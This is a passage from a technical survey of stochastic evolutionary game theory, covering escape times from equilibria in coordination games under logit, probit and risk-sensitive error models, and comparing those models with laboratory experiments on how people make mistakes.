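A third action makes probit harder to analyse. Suppose an agent picks an action with payoff 0 when the best action has payoff 1. Under logit, the cost is 1 whatever the third action's payoff. Under probit, the shocks must raise the chosen action's payoff above both others, so the cost is 1/4 if the third action's payoff is at most 1/2, but rises to 1/3 if that payoff is also 1. In *Exit from Equilibrium in Coordination Games under Probit Choice*, Arigapudi uses optimal control theory to find the exit costs and likeliest exit paths for a class of three-action coordination games, first taking the noise to zero and then letting the population grow.

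On other networks, changing the error rule can also change the most probable path. On the star, the hub switches first under uniform mistakes, while leaves switch first under logit with summed payoffs, so we have to find the path again for each rule. Norman shows that a modified form of Ellison's correction for intermediate stops still applies. A stop belongs on the path if the probability of reaching it, times the probability of going on from there, exceeds the probability of going the whole way directly.

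### When agents revise at the same time

The Gibbs formula relies on a revising agent's neighbours keeping their actions fixed. If they revise at the same time, the agent responds to actions they may be about to change, and its payoff gain no longer equals the change in the potential Φ.

Two linked agents with α = 1 and β = 5 show the effect. These are the long-run probabilities.

| profile | Φ | one agent revises at a time | both revise every period |
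|---|---|---|---|
| all-A | 2 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| all-B | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| each mixed profile | 0 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 |

The values for all-B and the mixed profiles are almost exactly reversed. When both agents revise at once, a mismatched pair swaps actions every period and stays mismatched until one agent makes a mistake. The mean time from all-B to all-A changes much less, to about 449 revisions (224 periods) from 300 when agents revise one at a time. The barrier is 1 in both cases.

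If everyone revises every period and payoffs are summed, there is still an exact formula. The probability of moving from profile x to profile y is the product over agents of

exp(uᵢ(yᵢ, x)/η) / Dᵢ(x),

where uᵢ(yᵢ, x) is agent i's payoff from its new action against its neighbours' old ones, and Dᵢ(x) is the sum of exp(payoff/η) over i's two options. Each link contributes two terms to the total payoff, one for each end's new action against the other's old action. Swapping x and y leaves this total unchanged. Detailed balance therefore holds if π(x) is proportional to the product of all the Dᵢ(x). At low noise, the likeliest profile is the one that gives agents the highest total payoff from best replies to it. In the standard game, that is all-A.

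If a random subset of agents revises each period, even this formula fails in general. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, who allow any pattern of revision opportunities, found that a profile with maximum potential then need not be stochastically stable. Here is an example of how that can happen. Three players always receive the same payoff, which depends on how many of them choose Y instead of X:

| players choosing Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
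|---|---|---|---|---|
| payoff to each | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |

The common payoff is a potential function, and it is highest at all-X. If logit players revise one at a time, leaving all-X requires payoff losses totaling 1 + 9 = 10 and leaving all-Y requires losses of 9.5, so all-X is stochastically stable. But if two players can revise together, each gives up only 1 by switching from X to Y, because each expects the other to stay at X. The third player's best reply is then Y. Leaving all-X now requires losses of 2, while leaving all-Y still requires 9.5, so all-Y is stochastically stable.

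This shortcut works because the first switch to Y greatly increases the payoff lost in the second. In a coordination game, a switch makes it easier for neighbours to follow, so agents who switch simultaneously give up at least as much payoff as agents who switch in turn. Newton proves that asymmetry towards A still holds when agents choose simultaneously and independently. All-A therefore remains stochastically stable on every network, provided the process has a unique long-run distribution.

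### Slow expanders and fast grids

Montanari and Saberi test whether their contrast between networks depends on logit errors or on agents revising one at a time. They allow agents to revise together or separately, and do not require detailed balance. An agent must be at least as likely to choose A when more neighbours play it, and must choose A with probability at most exp(−2β) when B is the better reply. Here β only indexes how rare mistakes are. These conditions cover the simultaneous-revision models of Ellison and of Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

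Their first proposition is about networks where everyone has K neighbours and every group of up to a fixed share of the agents has at least λ outside neighbours per member. If

λ > 3K/4 + hK/2, with h = α/(2 + α),

the time to reach all-A is at least exp(cβn), where the constant c doesn't depend on n. The reason is that links from a group of A-players are spread over many different agents, so few agents have enough A-neighbours to want to play A. Without further mistakes, the group shrinks.

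The condition is demanding because members of a large connected group also link to each other, which leaves at most about K − 2 outside neighbours per member. The proposition therefore requires K > 8/(1 − 2h), or at least 9 neighbours for a tiny advantage and at least 25 for α = 1. It doesn't cover the random network with four neighbours, where Montanari and Saberi's logit result gives a barrier proportional to n for α below 2.

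The second proposition gives an upper bound of exp(cβ) on the time to reach all-A on a d-dimensional grid, again with c independent of n. The proof uses a coupling argument like Young's and requires a lower bound on the probability of mistakes, since agents would stay at all-B if they never made any. With that condition, the contrast between slow expanders and fast grids holds for a wide class of rules, though the barrier sizes do not carry over.

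### Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents

Agents may also differ from logit agents in how they evaluate a risky payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study a well-mixed population whose agents meet random opponents. Instead of the expected payoff, each agent uses

(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θ × payoff)].

For small θ, this is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Agents with positive θ seek risk and those with negative θ avoid it. At θ = 0, it equals the expected payoff.

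Mohammadi and colleagues give an example in which a high-payoff action earns 4 against itself and 0 in a mismatch, and a safe action earns 3 against itself and 2 in a mismatch. At θ = 0 the safe action is risk-dominant. They prove that, in games with this kind of conflict between payoff and risk dominance, large populations have a critical θ above which everyone playing the high-payoff action is stochastically stable, and below which everyone playing the safe action is. This holds for both uniform mistakes and logit.

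They note that the critical value can differ between the two rules. In this example we can find both values exactly, using y = exp(θ). Under uniform mistakes, the selected equilibrium switches when the best-response threshold is half the population, which gives y³ = y + 1 and θ ≈ 0.28. Under logit, it switches when the evaluated payoff gap averages zero over all population shares, which gives y³ = y + 2 and θ ≈ 0.42. For risk attitudes θ between these values, the two rules select opposite equilibria.

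If one action gives at least as high a payoff as the other both when players match and when they don't, and a strictly higher one in at least one of these cases, it wins at every θ under both rules. Action A meets this condition in the standard game, so reducing a game to the standard one would again hide the effect.

Mohammadi and colleagues also simulate two populations of 100 agents under uniform mistakes and find that changing one population's attitude to risk changes where most runs end. These simulations provide little evidence about escape because each run has 1,500 revisions and a mistake probability of about 1 in 22,000, so more than nine in ten runs contain no mistakes. They mostly show how attitudes to risk change the basins of attraction.

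### A population split by attitudes to risk

Differences in attitudes to risk can leave a population permanently divided. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026), all agents face the same payoffs, but a share p has a higher θ and is therefore more risk-seeking than the rest. This group prefers the high-payoff action once a share τ₁ of the whole population plays it, while the other group needs a larger share τ₂. If p is between τ₁ and τ₂, there is a polarised equilibrium in which the more risk-seeking group plays the high-payoff action and the other group plays the safe one.

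Under uniform mistakes in a large population, the polarised state is the only stochastically stable one when

2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1.

The left-hand condition compares the polarised state with the state where everyone plays safe. Moving from the safe state to the polarised state takes mistakes by a share τ₁ of the population, while moving back takes mistakes by a share p − τ₁. The right-hand condition makes the same comparison with the state where everyone plays the high-payoff action. Some p satisfies both conditions only if the two thresholds differ by more than 1/2.

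In their example, the high-payoff action earns 4 against itself and 0 in a mismatch, while the safe action earns 2 against itself and 3 in a mismatch. Of 100 agents, 30 have θ = 2 and 70 have θ = −0.5, which gives thresholds of about 0.02 and 0.88 respectively. It takes 3 mistakes to move from everyone playing safe to the polarised state and 28 to go back. It takes 13 to reach the polarised state from everyone playing the high-payoff action and 58 to go back. The average payoff is 1.97 in the polarised state, compared with 2 if everyone plays safe and 4 if everyone plays the high-payoff action. Every agent would prefer that everyone play the high-payoff action, both by expected payoff and by its own evaluation of risk.

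The theorem covers only uniform mistakes, but logit noise gives the same answer in this example. In a large population, the resistance per agent is about 0.009 for moving from the all-safe state to the polarised state and 0.19 for moving back. It is 0.05 for moving from the high-payoff state to the polarised state and 0.59 for moving back.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how many agents a planner would have to make more risk-seeking. If all 100 agents start at θ = 0, raising 34 of them to θ = 2 makes the high-payoff convention the only stochastically stable state. Raising only 20 produces the polarised state, where the average payoff is 1.92, below the 2 that everyone earned before the change.

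## What experiments show about people's errors

The escape-time formulas assume that people err independently and share the same constant β. Under logit, mistakes that lose more payoff are also rarer. In laboratory tests, people choose the best reply to the previous round at least about nine times in ten, and they usually make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more payoff. But errors became rarer with experience in two of the three main experiments, and some people err repeatedly. Even two or three stubborn players can shorten an escape from tens of thousands of rounds to a few dozen or fewer.

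The question also matters in practice. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Nax (2021), in *What noise matters?*, point out that policy-makers increasingly try to change social norms, such as open defecation, and rely on this theory to do so.

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments, reported in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020), *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), and *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues).

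| experiment | people | who interacts | rounds | best replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäs and Helbing | 260 | groups of 20 on a circle, four neighbours each | 150 | 96% |
| Lim and Neary | 240 | groups of 20, everyone with everyone | 200 | 92% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 100 | two sides of ten, paired at random across sides | 200 | over 90% |

### Cheap and costly mistakes on a circle

Mäs and Helbing's participants chose red or blue. They earned one point for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus P points for choosing their own type's colour. Half the seats were assigned to the red type and half to the blue type, in alternation. Participants saw their neighbours' last choices, but they didn't know the shape of the network or anyone else's payoffs.

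The logit rule fitted their choices well, with an estimated β of 1.5 per point and a standard error of 0.02. At this β, people make a mistake that loses one point 18% of the time, three points 1.1% of the time, and five points 0.06% of the time. In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed the individual choices from these experiments and also found that errors that lost more points were rarer. Some people made more errors than others, but errors showed little clustering in time or along the network.

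The experiment also tests the idea of a barrier. Everyone playing their own colour is an equilibrium at both P = 1 and P = 3. If people revise one at a time, the first person to switch at P = 1 loses one point and the next person of the same type gains by following, so the barrier Γ to a single shared colour is 1. At P = 3, the first switch loses three points and each of the next eight loses one, so the barrier is 11. With β = 1.5, exp(βΓ) is about 4.5 choices at P = 1 and 15 million at P = 3, while a session has 3,000 choices.

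All three groups with P = 1 soon settled on a single colour, and all three with P = 3 kept the mixed pattern for 150 rounds. Both results match what the barriers predict, although participants revised simultaneously. The groups with P = 1 may also have had a head start towards a single colour, since only 78% of participants chose their own colour in the first round.

The logit model did worse when Mäs and Helbing rewired the circle so that people had neighbours only of the other type. With simultaneous revision and P = 1, the model predicts that the two types will swap colours every round and stay mismatched for the whole session. Instead, all three groups quickly agreed on one colour. People apparently noticed the swapping and stopped replying to the previous round. Independent errors are a poor assumption when people can easily see that their neighbours won't repeat their last choices.

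### People who keep making the same mistake

In Lim and Neary's game, each group of 20 contained two camps, one preferring action a and the other action b. A player's payoff was an average over the other 19 players. The game had three equilibria: everyone played a, everyone played b, or each camp played its preferred action.

Errors became rarer over the 200 rounds, and they were far from independent. Someone who had just made an error made another about half the time, compared with 3–4% for someone who had just played a best reply. Errors also came mainly from the camp that disliked the prevailing action. When a was the best reply for everyone, the camp preferring b erred 18–35% of the time, depending on the treatment, and the other camp 1–7%. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness.

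Logit predicts that people err more when the best reply pays less and when the mistake pays more. Lim and Neary found only the first effect and conclude that logit doesn't fit. This seems a weak test because, for a given camp and best reply, both payoffs are linear in the number of others playing a, and one always rises as the other falls. The regression can only separate them by comparing different camps or different best replies, and those comparisons also differ in who is unhappy with the prevailing action. The evidence against independent errors is much stronger.

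### Errors that ask for more

A player with only two actions has only one possible mistake at a time. Hwang and colleagues gave people five actions and paid them only if both partners chose the same one. The actions divided the gains differently between the two sides, and people knew only their own side's payoffs.

Of 1,012 errors, 83% were choices that would pay the player at least as much as the best reply if the partner matched them. The authors call such errors intentional. If errors were made at random, about 62% would still fit this definition, based on a weighted average of the chance rates the authors report for each best reply. Intentional errors were therefore more common than chance would produce, but by less than the 83% figure alone suggests.

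In all five sessions, people made errors less often when an error lost them more, but the effect was modest. An extra loss of 100 tokens, about what a person earned in an average round, cut the odds of an error by 27–45%. Fewer than 10% of all choices were errors, whereas under a pure logit rule with a β this low, people would make mistakes that lose 100 tokens at least a third of the time. The regression can fit both the modest effect and the low error rate because it gives each person a separate baseline error rate, which the logit rule in the escape-time formulas doesn't have.

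Uniform errors fit none of the three experiments well. Logit with a single β fits the circle data well, but a model of the other two experiments must let errors also depend on the person, on whom the current convention favours, and on experience.

β may not be a fixed trait either. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinated more often when the payoffs they faced came from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, which depends on this context. A β measured in one game may therefore be wrong for another.

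### From a measured β to an escape time

Suppose 20 people play the standard game with α = 1, and each earns four points when everyone plays B, as they would for matching all four neighbours on the circle. With averaged payoffs, a β of 1.5 per point becomes 6, and the initial error rate is 0.25%.

On a ring where each person has two neighbours, the formula for lasting rows gives about 630 revisions before A gains a lasting foothold. Half the ring plays A after about 35 revisions per person. On the complete graph, the exact sum gives about 58,000 revisions per person. A session of 150 rounds would usually be long enough to see the ring escape, but almost never the complete graph.

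These figures are for a population in which everyone follows the same logit rule. Suppose instead that a few of the 20 people on the complete graph always play A, while the rest keep β = 6.

| people who always play A | mean revisions per person until half the group plays A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58,000 |
| 1 | 660 |
| 2 | 31 |
| 3 | 5 |

Each stubborn player removes one of the least likely steps of the escape. This shortens the escape so much that the average error rate alone can't predict how long a small group will take. Two groups with the same error rate can have very different escape times if errors are spread evenly in one and concentrated in a few people in the other.

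### Have groups been seen to change equilibrium?

The best-known evidence of lock-in comes from experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) analyses these experiments. Participants chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round, usually for ten rounds. They earned the most by matching the group's median effort or, in other treatments, its minimum. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, and in most treatments everyone is better off at higher efforts.

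In the median games, groups of nine always converged to the equilibrium set by their first-round median, even though that equilibrium varied between groups and was usually inefficient. At least five people must change together to move an established median. In the minimum game with 14 to 16 people, one low choice is enough to lower the minimum, and groups drifted down to the lowest effort. The minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases where it could still fall.

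Crawford argues that noise in these games dies out as people learn to predict each other. In Crawford's model, people adjust towards the median or minimum of the last round's choices, subject to individual random shocks. If the variances of the shocks shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, play settles permanently at one equilibrium. Which equilibrium it reaches then depends on where the group started and on its early shocks, rather than on stochastic stability.

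A similar argument applies to logit choice if β rises over time. The chance of escape in round t is roughly exp(−β(t)Γ). If β(t) grows like c ln t, this chance is roughly t^(−cΓ), and its sum over all rounds is finite when cΓ > 1. The group may then never escape.

Hwang and colleagues' estimates imply that the odds of an error halved every 30 to 136 rounds, depending on the session. If that decline continued indefinitely, each group would make only a finite number of further errors. But errors could level off at some low rate, and 200 rounds are too few to tell which would happen. Mäs and Nax found that people kept making errors. Outside the laboratory, newcomers may sustain the noise, and Crawford accepts that a model with permanent noise makes sense if people continually enter and leave.

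Some groups change equilibrium. Lim and Neary counted between 5 and 27 moves between basins of attraction in each session. The count includes brief visits, so it probably overstates how often a settled convention broke down. Some equilibria are also much easier to leave than others. In one treatment, errors by three people are enough to move the group out of the equilibrium where each camp plays its favourite, but leaving all-b takes nine. If people erred independently at that treatment's average rate of 10.8%, nine or more would err in the same round only about once in 9,000 rounds. Frequent moves therefore suggest equilibria that few errors can upset, or errors that several people make together and repeat.

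One of the four groups with P = 3 on Mäs and Helbing's rewired circle also lost its shared colour after a single person deviated. Their model had predicted that a shared colour would be fragile there.

Whether noise pushes groups towards the risk-dominant action is less clear. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) found that experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium even though it was risk-dominated. Among inexperienced groups, the shape of the network made no difference to how often they reached that equilibrium. Frey and colleagues add that people's reactions to deviations from an established equilibrium challenge the idea that noise favours risk dominance. This suggests that people try to reach the better outcome instead of just responding to the last round, though it doesn't contradict the theory's predictions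 for the very long run.

### How much a session can reveal about rare escapes

Mäs and Helbing's three groups with P = 3 played the original circle for 450 rounds in total and never left the mixed pattern. If escape times are exponential, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the mean escape time is at least about 150 rounds. The data are consistent with a mean of 500 rounds or a million.

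Hwang and colleagues make a similar calculation for their game. Leaving a convention usually takes at least six errors among the ten people on one side, which happens less than once in 6,000 rounds if people err 10% of the time. Three of their five sessions settled on one convention and the other two on different ones, but they draw no conclusion about long-run behaviour from this because such departures are so rare.

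Crawford goes further and says that "no amount of real data can refute a long-run prediction". That is true of stochastic stability, which concerns only a limit, but the escape-time formulas are easier to test because they predict the wait at a given noise level. Experimenters could choose games with low barriers, where escapes are common, and check whether the logarithm of the mean wait rises in proportion to the barrier. In a session with 3,000 choices, escapes can occur regularly only if βΓ is below about 8, which at β = 1.5 per point means barriers of up to about five points.
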